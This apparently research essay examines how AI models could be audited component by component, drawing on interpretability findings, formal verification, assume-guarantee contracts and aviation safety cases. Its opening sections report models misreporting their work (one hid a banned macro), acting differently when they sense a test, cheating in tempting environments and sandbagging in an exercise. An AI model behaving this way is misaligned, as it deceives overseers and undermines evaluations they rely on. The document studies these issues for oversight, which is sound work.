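Developers now include some analysis of a new model's internals in its system card, the document they publish about its abilities and risks. This analysis has so far been most clearly useful for explaining behaviour that other tests had already found. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not.

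In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method that traces causes through the model supported this explanation.

Internal analysis also revealed things that the models' text did not. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line saying it had used none. The descriptions from the internal analysis referred to misleading a grader, but nothing in the visible text did. The Claude Mythos 5 system card reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive.

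The most frequent finding is signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. For Opus 4.6, these signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test. They appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. These figures are more useful for comparing situations than as exact rates, because the descriptions often contain false details and the researchers chose the cut-off arbitrarily.

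In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card contains little estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This omission is serious because readers cannot tell whether the model would act better or worse in real use. If recognising tests depended on one module, an auditor could ablate it, repeat the audit and measure the difference.

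### Checking only what changed

Comparing a model with an earlier version can save a lot of work. Taylor and colleagues did not let the auditors work out which original models the five came from. One of the five, Yew, was a copy of a small model the auditors already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing, yet the auditors put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. Comparing the weights would probably have shown at once that it wasn't. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activity before and after extra training. That agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting.

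An auditor who assumes that an unchanged component will behave as before can be wrong, because its inputs may have changed. Suppose the component computes a function $f$ and used to receive the residual stream $h$. If an update to an earlier component changes what that component adds to the stream by $\delta$, the unchanged component now computes $f(h+\delta)$ instead of $f(h)$. Its old audit applies only if the new inputs resemble the ones that the auditor tested.

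Small changes to the input can greatly change how a whole model behaves. Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function for random numbers. It described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the same model with the same weights made the mistake in only 1 of 30. In the sandbagging exercise, one model did badly at hacking challenges when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation, and recovered its full ability when the indentation was two spaces.

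An update can also change how strongly a model reacts to the same input. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. An auditor who had tested Fable 5.1 and concluded that the sentence hardly mattered would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

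After an update to component 7 of the invented model, the auditor would have to recheck more than component 7:

- **The weights.** The auditor should confirm that the other 19 components really are identical to the audited versions.
- **The inputs to other components.** Running the same large set of texts through both versions would show which components now receive something new. Those components need their checks again.
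- **The router, if there is one.** Even a small change in the stream can alter which experts have the highest scores, so the model may use unchanged experts in new combinations.
- **Long tasks.** A changed component directly affects only the layers after it while the model is producing one token. Once the model has written that token, every layer can receive different inputs.
- **The surroundings.** New instructions or tools change the inputs even if no weights change, and an alarm threshold set for the old version may no longer suit the new one.

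The auditor would have to repeat 50 of the original 200 checks if the update changed the inputs to only four other components, and all 200 if it changed the inputs to all of them. Even the smallest audit of an update has to start by running the complete new version, because the auditor can't otherwise know which components' inputs changed.

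## Verifying one component against a specification

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those only an attacker would think of, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. This makes proofs attractive for absence claims. But an auditor first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the component must or must not do. Engineers can write one for a component that steers a car, but nobody yet knows how to specify most of the harms that people fear from language models.

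### From an interface to a bound

A proof about one component takes four steps:

1. Define the interface. An MLP reads one vector and writes one vector, while an attention head also reads the vectors of earlier tokens.
2. State the input conditions, which are the range of inputs that the proof will cover.
3. State the guarantee, which is what must be true of the output.
4. Compute a bound on the output over all the allowed inputs, and compare it with the guarantee.

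An invented component with two neurons shows the arithmetic. It reads two numbers, $x_1$ between 0 and 3 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and computes

$$n_1 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\,x_2-x_1), \qquad y = n_1+n_2.$$

Engineers call neurons like these, which replace negative values with zero, ReLUs. The guarantee is that $y$ never exceeds 3.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find a bound. It tracks only the smallest and largest values each quantity could have. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is at least $0-2=-2$ and at most $3-1=2$, so $n_1$ lies between 0 and 2. By the same reasoning, $n_2$ also lies between 0 and 2. Their sum $y$ lies between 0 and 4, and the proof fails because 4 is more than 3.

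The guarantee still holds, because the component computes the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is never more than 2. Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to reach their maximum at the same time, which cannot happen because $n_1$ is positive only if $x_1$ is larger and $n_2$ is positive only if $x_2$ is larger.

Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, have two main ways to do better. They can split the problem into cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $n_2=0$ and $y$ is at most 2, and the other case is the mirror image. Or they can bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a single number. Writing $d$ for $x_1-x_2$, the neuron $n_1$ never exceeds $d/2+1$ and $n_2$ never exceeds $-d/2+1$, so

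$$y \le \left(\tfrac{d}{2}+1\right)+\left(-\tfrac{d}{2}+1\right) = 2.$$

The line shows how each neuron depends on the inputs, so the two dependences can cancel. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won the field's annual contest in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

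In a real transformer, the input conditions are hard to choose. The auditor could record the range of each input over many texts, but an unusual text might produce inputs outside that range, where the proof doesn't apply. A condition that holds for every text would be safer. For example, transformers rescale the residual stream before each MLP, which limits the length of the vector the MLP receives. But this condition also allows many vectors that no text produces, and the bound has to cover those too.

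### Why large networks are hard to verify

Splitting into cases soon takes a lot of computation. Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, and every further neuron doubles the number, so 50 neurons have about $10^{15}$. Good verifiers rule out most patterns without examining them one by one. But verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

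A verifier can instead split the input range into small boxes. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a program that processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second on a neural controller for a small drone, more than five times the rate of an existing tool. The competition's version of that problem has 275 parameters and six inputs, so halving the range of each input gives only 64 boxes. Doing the same for an attention head that works in 64 dimensions would give $2^{64}$ boxes, which would take about 93,000 years to process at the same speed.

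The 2026 competition shows what verifiers now attempt. Its largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The benchmark devoted to transformers used two image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The team behind α,β-CROWN had made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Two other benchmarks, with networks of up to 68 million parameters, also included vision transformers, but allowed only four or five input numbers to vary. The one language task, sentence classification, used a network with about 4,000 parameters, whereas a single expert in one layer of Mixtral has about 180 million.

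Rounding is a further difficulty because many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while real hardware rounds them. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest rules on counterexamples, which are inputs that violate a guarantee. Earlier contests had accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so in principle one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Anyone who relies on a proof in a safety case should explain how it allows for rounding.

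#### What smaller pieces save

If the computation needed for verification grows so quickly with size, verifying pieces should take much less of it than verifying the whole. Duong, Shriver and colleagues measured this benefit in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Their program, CoVeNN, cuts a network into consecutive blocks of layers and uses the proved output range of each block as the input condition for the next. They tested it on seven image networks, checking 20 properties of each, for example that small changes to an image would not change its classification.

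| Method | Properties proved, of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN on the whole network | 11 |
| NeuralSAT on the whole network | 14 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

Most of the gain came from using less memory. The largest network had 110 layers but only 706,000 parameters, and both ordinary verifiers ran out of memory on it. CoVeNN cut it into three blocks and proved 13 of its 20 properties. On the smallest image classifier, which fit in memory whole, CoVeNN proved no more than NeuralSAT did alone. The submitted version of the paper lists 42 properties that no tool could prove or disprove.

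The blocks in these experiments had no separate functions. Any deep network has layers, so the saving does not depend on modules in the sense that matters for auditing. Modules with narrow interfaces would still help, because every number that crosses a cut needs its own bound. CoVeNN therefore gives priority to cuts that few numbers cross. In a transformer, the whole residual stream crosses every cut between layers.

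Lee and colleagues, who divided a text classifier into one part per class, say in their introduction that such parts make verification significantly more scalable. But they report no verification times and leave verifying the parts to future work. They expect the work of verifying a part to depend on the part's size rather than the whole model's. Whether this would reduce the total work depends on how steeply work rises with size. Each of their 14 parts kept half of the model's units, so verifying all 14 would take seven times as much work as verifying the whole model if work were proportional to size, but far less if work doubled with every added unit.

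### Shortening a proof by understanding the mechanism

Verification normally uses no explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head learned to attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and to copy whatever it attended to.

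The researchers then proved lower limits on accuracy, using more or less of this explanation:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% at best |

The middle proof relies on a mathematical fact about such simple transformers. The model is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences, built from the same numbers but with at most three different ones in each. There are far fewer of these simpler sequences to check. The shortest proofs go further by replacing the attention calculation with the rule "larger numbers get more attention" and assuming the worst case for whatever the rule leaves out.

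That last assumption loosens the bound. The rule describes the attention calculation extremely well, since the calculation's main pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next. But the calculation multiplies several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but nobody had a short explanation of why, so the proof could not rely on the cancellation. Bushnaq and colleagues had to restrict the adversarial search in VPD because of the same kind of noise.

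Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for models that followed the rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Grading explanations may be the more realistic use for now, because a guarantee of 95.3% average accuracy would be a poor basis for an absence claim, even if someone could obtain one for a large model.

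A newer line of work applies verifiers directly to circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit $C$ whose output provably stays close to that of the full model $G$:

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ in a range } Z.$$

To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full model, feed both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference. They can also require the circuit to keep working while the parts outside it take any values they could reach on inputs in the chosen range. This second check is the test that the six-piece "princess" subnetwork failed, but with a proof that holds only for that range. On image models, circuits that earlier methods found by sampling stopped matching the full model after tiny changes to the input.

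Hadad and colleagues also give a toy circuit in which two unneeded parts cancel each other, like the VPD pieces that added and subtracted 5. An auditor who tries removing parts one at a time would keep both, and could therefore verify a larger component than necessary.

### Proving that a property makes a system safe

A proved property matters only if it prevents something bad. In robotics and aviation, engineers can prove that connection too. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed writing contracts for the neural components of autonomous systems, so that the rest of the design could rely on them. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, have now joined the two halves of such an argument in software that checks every step. Let $N$ be the network, $S$ the ordinary software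 around it, $W$ a model of the physical world, $\Phi$ the safety property and $\psi$ the specification. They prove

$$\psi(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall f:\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi\bigl(W(S(f))\bigr).$$

A verifier can prove the left half, that the network meets its specification. People use a theorem prover to prove the right half, that any controller meeting the specification keeps the system safe. If the developer retrains the network, only the left half needs a new proof.

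Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network reads the latest position $x_0$ and the previous one $x_1$, and returns a change in velocity $c$. Its specification is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

$$|c + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25.$$

The car has just moved by about $x_0-x_1$, so without a correction it would next be near $x_0+(x_0-x_1)=2x_0-x_1$. The condition requires the correction to bring this predicted position to within 1.25 of the centre. Wind can make the prediction wrong by up to 1, and sensor errors can add up to 0.75, because the latest reading counts twice and the previous one once. The car therefore stays within $1.25+1+0.75=3$ units of the centre, and its next reading is within 3.25. The input condition then holds again, so the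 same argument applies at every later step.

The guarantee has no time limit, whereas tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a fixed period and slow down sharply as that period grows. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in four theorem provers. They also proved indefinite safety for a model of a medical device that changes continuously rather than in steps.

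This guarantee holds only if the model of the world is right. The theorem doesn't cover a gust that changes the wind by 2 units, for example. The method doesn't depend on modularity inside the network, which Daggitt and colleagues regard as having no meaningful parts. They treat the whole network as one component with two inputs and one output, each a number with a known physical meaning. An auditor would like to find components inside a language model whose inputs and outputs are as well understood.

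### What nobody can yet specify

The specifications in the 2026 competition all concern numbers. They require, for example, that a small change to an image does not change its classification, that a larger input gives a larger output, or that a controller stays stable. "Does not help to plan harm" is not a numerical condition like these. The same description of a poison's effects can help a doctor or a murderer, depending on what the reader knows and intends. To produce a proof like the one for the car, the auditor would need a mathematical model of how text leads to harm, in place of the equations for wind and position.

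A component deep inside a language model is harder still to specify, because its output is a vector that only other components read. Some bounds on that vector are easy to prove. For example, a VPD piece adds the vector $(v\cdot h)\,u$ to the output of its matrix, so if $h$ has length at most $R$, the added vector has length at most $R\,\|u\|\,\|v\|$. But a verifier couldn't use such a bound to determine whether component 7 of the invented model helps to design pathogens, because even a short vector can encode a dangerous fact. A verifier could use a label such as "names of chemicals" only if someone defined exactly which vectors represent names of chemicals.

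Proofs over ranges of inputs are also poorly suited to text. Every point near an image is another image, but most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word. A proof over a range of vectors therefore covers many inputs that can't occur, and it may leave out a simple rephrasing because rephrasing can change many tokens at once.

#### Settling for statistics

A statistical guarantee requires only a way to recognise failures in examples, not a formula that defines them. Lee and colleagues give one for their classifier. Its parts disagreed with the full model on 5.21% of the boundary cases they tested. For $n$ random cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

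$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

at 95% confidence. Their margin was 1.15 percentage points, which implies about 14,000 cases, so they could put the true rate at no more than 6.36%.

Testing for rare harms requires much larger samples. An auditor would need about 3 million random tests with no failures to show, with 95% confidence, that failures occur less than once in a million uses. Even within that limit, a model that answered a billion requests might fail nearly a thousand times. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and an attacker can send others.

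Mathematicians have also proved limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For large networks, these limits are often too loose to be informative. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an informative limit that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for LLaMA 2, but it applies only to a version whose weights they had compressed to two bits each. It also limits only the average error in predicting tokens, not the harm the model could cause.

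#### Specifying effects at the interface

Daggitt and colleagues began with the safety property of the whole car and worked back to what the network had to do. An auditor can do the same wherever the harmful effect is easy to recognise. For example, software around an AI agent can block every email to an unapproved address, whatever the model writes. The right half of the argument then holds for every possible $f$, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. This seems the most practical approach for actions, provided the software has no flaws. It helps much less with dangerous advice, because software can check an address far more reliably than it can judge what a paragraph would help someone do.

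Some useful guarantees about internal interfaces are true by design. In a mixture of experts, an expert that the router does not choose adds exactly zero to that layer's output. Other guarantees would need a proof, such as a specification that ablating component 7 never changes the probability of a refusal by more than one percentage point over some range of inputs. This has the same form as the guarantees of Hadad and colleagues, and it requires no definition of "pathogen". But it would only limit the component's effect on refusals, without showing whether its contribution is dangerous. Proving it would also require verifiers to handle far larger transformers than they do now.

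#### Finding the internal interfaces first

A more ambitious proposal is to look for the places where a model's modules exchange information before trying to specify what any module does. Modules need a consistent format for the information they exchange. If researchers could decode the format a model uses to pass plans between modules, they could write specifications about the plans themselves, such as that none includes switching off a monitor. Decoding one format would also make everything expressed in it readable, which could be much quicker than interpreting features one at a time.

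This depends on the model having such interfaces, and even human software sometimes lacks them. In the database program MySQL, one function that runs for almost every search is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables. It works well after two decades of improvements, in which programmers often reused whatever variable was at hand. There is even less pressure during training to keep a model's interfaces tidy, because no programmer has to maintain the result.

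## Combining component results into a safety case

Even with a proof or a good test result for every component, a safety case needs an argument that leads from those results to a claim about the whole model. Engineers in aviation and rail have worked on such arguments for decades. Their methods depend on knowing how components can affect one another, which is very hard to establish in a transformer.

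### The assume-guarantee rule

An assume-guarantee contract is a promise that a component behaves as stated provided its inputs meet stated conditions. The specification for the car in a crosswind has this form, since it covers only readings near the centre of the road. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, gives the established rule for combining two components that feed each other. If $p$ is a property of A's output and $q$ is a property of B's output, then

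$$\frac{A \text{ guarantees } p \text{ if } q \text{ holds} \qquad\quad B \text{ guarantees } q \text{ if } p \text{ holds}}{A \text{ and } B \text{ together guarantee both } p \text{ and } q}.$$

The rule looks circular, and it holds only under certain technical conditions. Suppose that two AI agents exchange messages, and that each always answers a harmless message harmlessly. If both start with a harmful message, they can keep sending harmful messages forever without breaking either contract. To rule this out, an auditor must show that the opening messages are harmless and that each reply depends only on earlier messages. It then follows step by step that every message is harmless, as with the car's safety. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order while the model produces one token, so there is no circularity at that stage, but there is when the model reads back its own text.

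The contracts also have to fit together. If component 4 of the invented 20-component model guarantees a vector of length at most 5, and component 9 assumes a length of at most 4, both contracts may be true and still support no conclusion about the pair. This mismatch is easy to overlook because of how engineers define a contract. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) counts a component as satisfying its contract whenever the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A component that receives inputs that violate its assumption therefore can't break its contract, whatever it does. An auditor who finds no broken contracts should check how often the assumptions held.

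The same contract wording can also mean different things in two components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning the contracts rely on. For example, component 4's contract might guarantee a mark on every request about poisons, when the component marks only requests that name a poison. If component 9 relies on the mark to decide when to refuse, it can miss requests that don't name the poison, and the safety argument fails.

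Rushby points out that people who design components separately would need unusual foresight to choose assumptions and guarantees that match. One remedy is to find the weakest assumption under which each component still delivers its guarantee, because other components can meet a weak assumption more easily. In a trained model, the components already suit one another because they were trained together, but nobody wrote down what each one relies on. An auditor has to infer each component's assumptions and guarantees from the finished model, and may miss an assumption that happened to hold in every test.

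### Partitioning and hidden assumptions

According to Rushby, combining results about components usually works well enough for properties that have to hold most of the time, but much less well for those that always have to hold. When a property that always has to hold fails, investigators generally find either that components interacted along a path nobody had considered, or that one of them behaved unexpectedly along a known path.

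Engineers close off unknown paths by enforcing barriers between components, which is called partitioning. In older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data, but it could not stop the flight management system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics, so they need other barriers. A small, carefully verified program called a separation kernel stops one function from writing into another's memory or monopolising the processor. On the network, extra devices limit when and how often each component can transmit. The list of permitted connections can take up many megabytes.

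Partitioning alone is enough only for claims that information does not flow from one place to another. Rushby gives the example of a program that removes secret details from documents before they reach an unclassified network. Partitioning can guarantee that no document bypasses the program, but someone still has to verify that the program removes the right details. Monitors and filters on known paths make failures rarer or less severe but do not eliminate them.

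Even a simple design can rest on assumptions that its designers have not noticed. Rushby's example is the self-checking pair, a common safeguard in critical systems. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, and a checker compares their answers and shuts the pair down if they differ. The obvious weakness is that both processors might fail in the same way. To find others, Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours for one that violates a stated property. Whenever it found a way for the pair to give a wrong answer without an alarm, he added an assumption that excluded the case and ran the search again. He ended with four assumptions:

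- If both processors are faulty, their answers differ.
- If the distributor sends two different wrong inputs to working processors, their answers differ.
- If the distributor sends the right input to a faulty processor and a wrong one to a working processor, their answers differ.
- If both processors receive the same input, it is the right one.

The distributor may be just a solder joint between two wires. It can still send different inputs, because one processor may read a weak voltage as a 1 and the other may read it as a 0. Ordinary analysis would probably also miss the assumption about two wrong inputs. Engineers often replace the processors' real calculation with a simple stand-in such as $x+1$, which never gives the same answer for two different inputs. Rushby left the calculation unspecified, so the model checker could consider functions that sometimes give the same answer for different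 inputs. Once he knew about the problem, he could remove it by having each processor pass its input to the checker along with its answer. He considered the cases with two simultaneous faults improbable, which left the assumption that the distributor never sends the same wrong input to both processors.

This four-part design assumes that its parts fail independently. A developer who uses two copies of a language model to check each other makes a similar assumption with much less reason to believe it, because copies with identical weights are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

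### What aviation regulators accept

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes and engines, which Rushby attributes to unexpected interactions between components. Regulators need to see how the components behave together in a particular system. They still follow that principle but now give some credit for work on components.

The main guidance on reusing software is the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the FAA still lists as active. It allows the developer of a component, such as an operating system, to obtain a letter of acceptance, but only after the FAA has approved a product that contains the component. Later projects can use the component without another review of its data if it is unchanged, they stay within the limits in the letter, and no new safety or performance concern arises. Acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance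 on the next.

The developer has to document the component's interfaces, its failure conditions, every assumption about how others will use it, and any behaviour that could harm the larger system. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the developer also states whether the component meets it fully, partly or not at all, and what work remains for the company that builds the component into a product. That work typically includes tests of timing, memory and integration on the computer that will run the software.

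The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) describes "incremental acceptance" for shared computer systems. Modules and applications can separately receive credit towards approval of the aircraft or engine, which remains the final decision. Developers can add new modules without seeking acceptance again for the existing ones.

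The 1996 failure of the rocket flight Ariane 501 illustrates why regulators are cautious. According to Conmy and Bate's *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, the designers did little testing of the reused subsystems because they had not changed them. The old evidence covered the same software in a different context, and the designers had overlooked differences in the computing platform and in how the subsystems would interact with the rest of the rocket.

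### Safety cases in modules

The argument for a system's safety can have modules too. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* proposes giving each module of a safety case an interface that lists the claims it supports, its evidence, the context it assumes, and anything it needs from other modules. When one module supplies a claim that another needs, the teams record the match in a contract. They also have to check that the modules' evidence and assumed contexts are consistent. For example, an argument that software is safe in a supervised laboratory can't support a case for releasing it to the public.

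A modular safety case saves the most work when something changes. A team can replace a module's evidence, or its whole argument, and leave the other modules alone as long as the contracts still hold. When an AI model is updated, contracts would let the auditor recheck only the components whose new inputs fall outside the range their contracts assume, instead of every component whose inputs have changed.

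Suppose the safety case for the invented model has 20 modules about components, one about how the components connect, and one that draws the conclusion. If the developer retrains component 7 and its new outputs stay within the ranges that the other components assume, the auditor revises one of the 22 modules and confirms that the contracts still hold. If the outputs go outside the ranges that four other components assume, the auditor has to revise at least five modules. If the update creates a new path between components, the module about connections fails, and the auditor has to re-examine every argument that relied on it.

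Kelly calls an argument about the shared infrastructure a "backplane" argument. In an aircraft, it would show that the computer keeps the functions' memory separate and that any interference over the network is predictable. The other modules can then rely on this argument, so each doesn't need its own about interference from every other function. Kelly also warns that two teams may each assume the other has dealt with a danger. At least one module has to cover interactions, because components can cause harm together even if each meets its contract.

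### Why a transformer lacks partitions

To make a backplane argument for a transformer, an auditor would have to show that its components affect one another only along listed paths. But all the layers share the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture blocks other paths as a separation kernel would. The auditor can measure how much one component affects another, but a small effect on tested inputs is weaker evidence than a barrier.

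The condition for an actual barrier is easy to write down. Suppose that component $i$ can write to the stream only in the directions that form the columns of a matrix $U_i$, and that component $j$ reads the stream through a matrix $R_j$. Component $i$ has no direct effect through these matrices if

$$R_j U_i = 0.$$

Nothing in training pushes this product to exactly zero. Superposition also makes zero less likely, because there are too few dimensions for every function to have a direction at right angles to all the others.

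Even an exact zero would leave two indirect paths from $i$ to $j$. A third component could read what $i$ wrote and pass it on to $j$. The rescaling step before each layer typically divides the stream by a measure of its size, so anything $i$ writes can also change the scale of what $j$ receives. A developer could close these paths by giving each group of components its own block of the stream, rescaling each block separately and allowing only listed connections between blocks. The result would resemble several smaller models working side by side, and would probably perform worse because the groups could no longer share information freely.

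The router in a mixture-of-experts model is closer to a barrier because it can exclude an expert at a given token, but attention heads can still bring in information that expert wrote at an earlier token.

Real partitions are much easier to build around a model than inside it. For example, software can block an agent's emails to unapproved addresses. But a safety case that relies on such a partition treats the whole model as one component, so the auditor still can't draw conclusions about the model from findings about its parts.

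### Adding up failure rates

Suppose that an auditor has nevertheless established partitions and contracts for the invented model, and wants to show that it fails on at most one task in 100,000. Suppose also that the model can fail only if at least one component breaks its contract. If component $i$ does so with probability $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{model fails}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{20}.$$

This inequality, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. If every component has the same failure limit and the limits sum to $10^{-5}$, each component can fail on at most $5\times10^{-7}$ of tasks, or one in two million.

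By the statistical "rule of three", if $n$ random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The auditor would therefore need 6 million failure-free trials for each component, compared with 300,000 for the whole model.

| What the auditor tests | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 300,000 |
| One component | 6 million |
| All 20 components, separately | 120 million |
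| All 20, with 95% confidence in the combined result | About 240 million |

The last row allows for the chance that some of the 20 results are wrong. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidence levels of independent results, so 20 results at 95% each would give a combined confidence of 36%. Raising the combined confidence to 95% requires about 99.7% confidence in each result, which roughly doubles the number of trials.

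Splitting the model therefore makes testing much more demanding, unless other evidence, such as proofs, replaces some of the tests. If the auditor could prove the contracts of 19 components, the remaining one could use the entire allowance of $10^{-5}$ and would need 300,000 trials. Testing the whole model would take no more trials than that, so splitting it would save effort only if each trial took less work or the proofs could be reused for later versions.

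A proof that covers some situations completely can immediately reduce the number of trials needed. Vin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that brakes automatically when it gets too close to the car in front. It relies on the median of three distance readings, which come from a radar sensor, a laser sensor and a camera that uses machine learning. If the radar and laser readings are both accurate, the median lies between them or equals one of them, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this and took the sensor makers' guarantees as given, so they did not have to simulate the 35% of situations in which both guarantees applied.

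Eight hours of simulation established that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59% with the guarantees, and at least 91.55% without them. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the guarantees gave a stronger result than eight hours without them. In a second example, a drone flying in wind, the guarantees covered 53% of situations and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. Writing the proofs for the car by hand took significant time, but an AI coding tool wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them. Such proofs are becoming quicker to produce. The results still depend on the sensor makers' guarantees and on the simulation being realistic, and a language model has no comparable guarantees for its internal components.

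Reusing component results can also save effort, although the invented model's results would have to be reused many times. Its 120 million component trials would be enough to test 400 products as whole models. After an update to one component, the auditor would need 6 million new trials of that component or 300,000 of the whole model. Retesting the component would be worthwhile only if each of its trials took less than a twentieth of the effort of a whole-model trial. This is possible, because running one component on stored vectors takes far less computation than completing a long task.

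Known independence reduces testing the most, but only when several components must fail together for the model to fail. If any one component can make the model fail, independence hardly changes the total failure probability. But if a harmful request has to get past two independent filters, each filter can miss about one in 316 and the pair will still miss only about one in 100,000, since $1/316^2$ is about $10^{-5}$. About 950 failure-free trials per filter would support the one-in-316 rate, with 95% confidence for each. The auditor would still need evidence that the filters are independent. Testing directly that they fail together at most once in 100,000 requests would take the same 300,000 trials the auditor hoped to avoid, so that evidence has to come from the design. The self-checking pair shows how easily a shared cause of failure can escape notice.

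### Adding up errors

Contracts can also allow for approximation. An auditor's description of a component might predict its output to within 0.01 instead of exactly. In a chain of components, each error then enters the next component, which may enlarge it. If every component adds an error of up to 0.01 and multiplies the error it receives by up to $L$, the largest possible error after $k$ components is

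$$e_k = L\,e_{k-1} + 0.01, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

With $L=1$, the bound after ten components is 0.1. With $L=2$, it is

$$0.01\,(1+2+4+\dots+512) = 10.23,$$

or more than 1,000 times the error of any one component. If each component instead halved the errors it received, the bound would never exceed 0.02. The usefulness of the combined description therefore depends much more on how the components respond to errors than on the accuracy of each description.

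The residual stream makes small values of $L$ difficult to guarantee, because each layer passes on the stream it received, including any errors. If a change in the stream can alter what a layer adds by up to 5% of the size of the change, the safe value for the whole layer is $L=1.05$. If each of 100 such layers introduces an error of 0.01, the total error could grow to about 26. The error in a real model might be much smaller, because errors often partly cancel and a layer may correct earlier ones. But an auditor can't assume either without evidence. Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle in their proofs about tiny transformers.

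An auditor could try to prove a smaller $L$ for the inputs that matter, or examine several consecutive components together so that errors inside the group can cancel. Larger groups give tighter bounds but are harder to verify, and grouping every component together would mean verifying the whole model.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI safety cases already divide their arguments in several ways. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that sketches of safety cases for particular methods could become building blocks for full cases. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, along with patterns for combining them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the modular version of a standard notation for safety arguments to connect four arguments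 about ethics, the wider system, purpose-built models and general-purpose models. The modules in these frameworks are parts of the argument or of the system around the model. None of the frameworks combines separate findings about a frontier model's internal components into a conclusion about the model.

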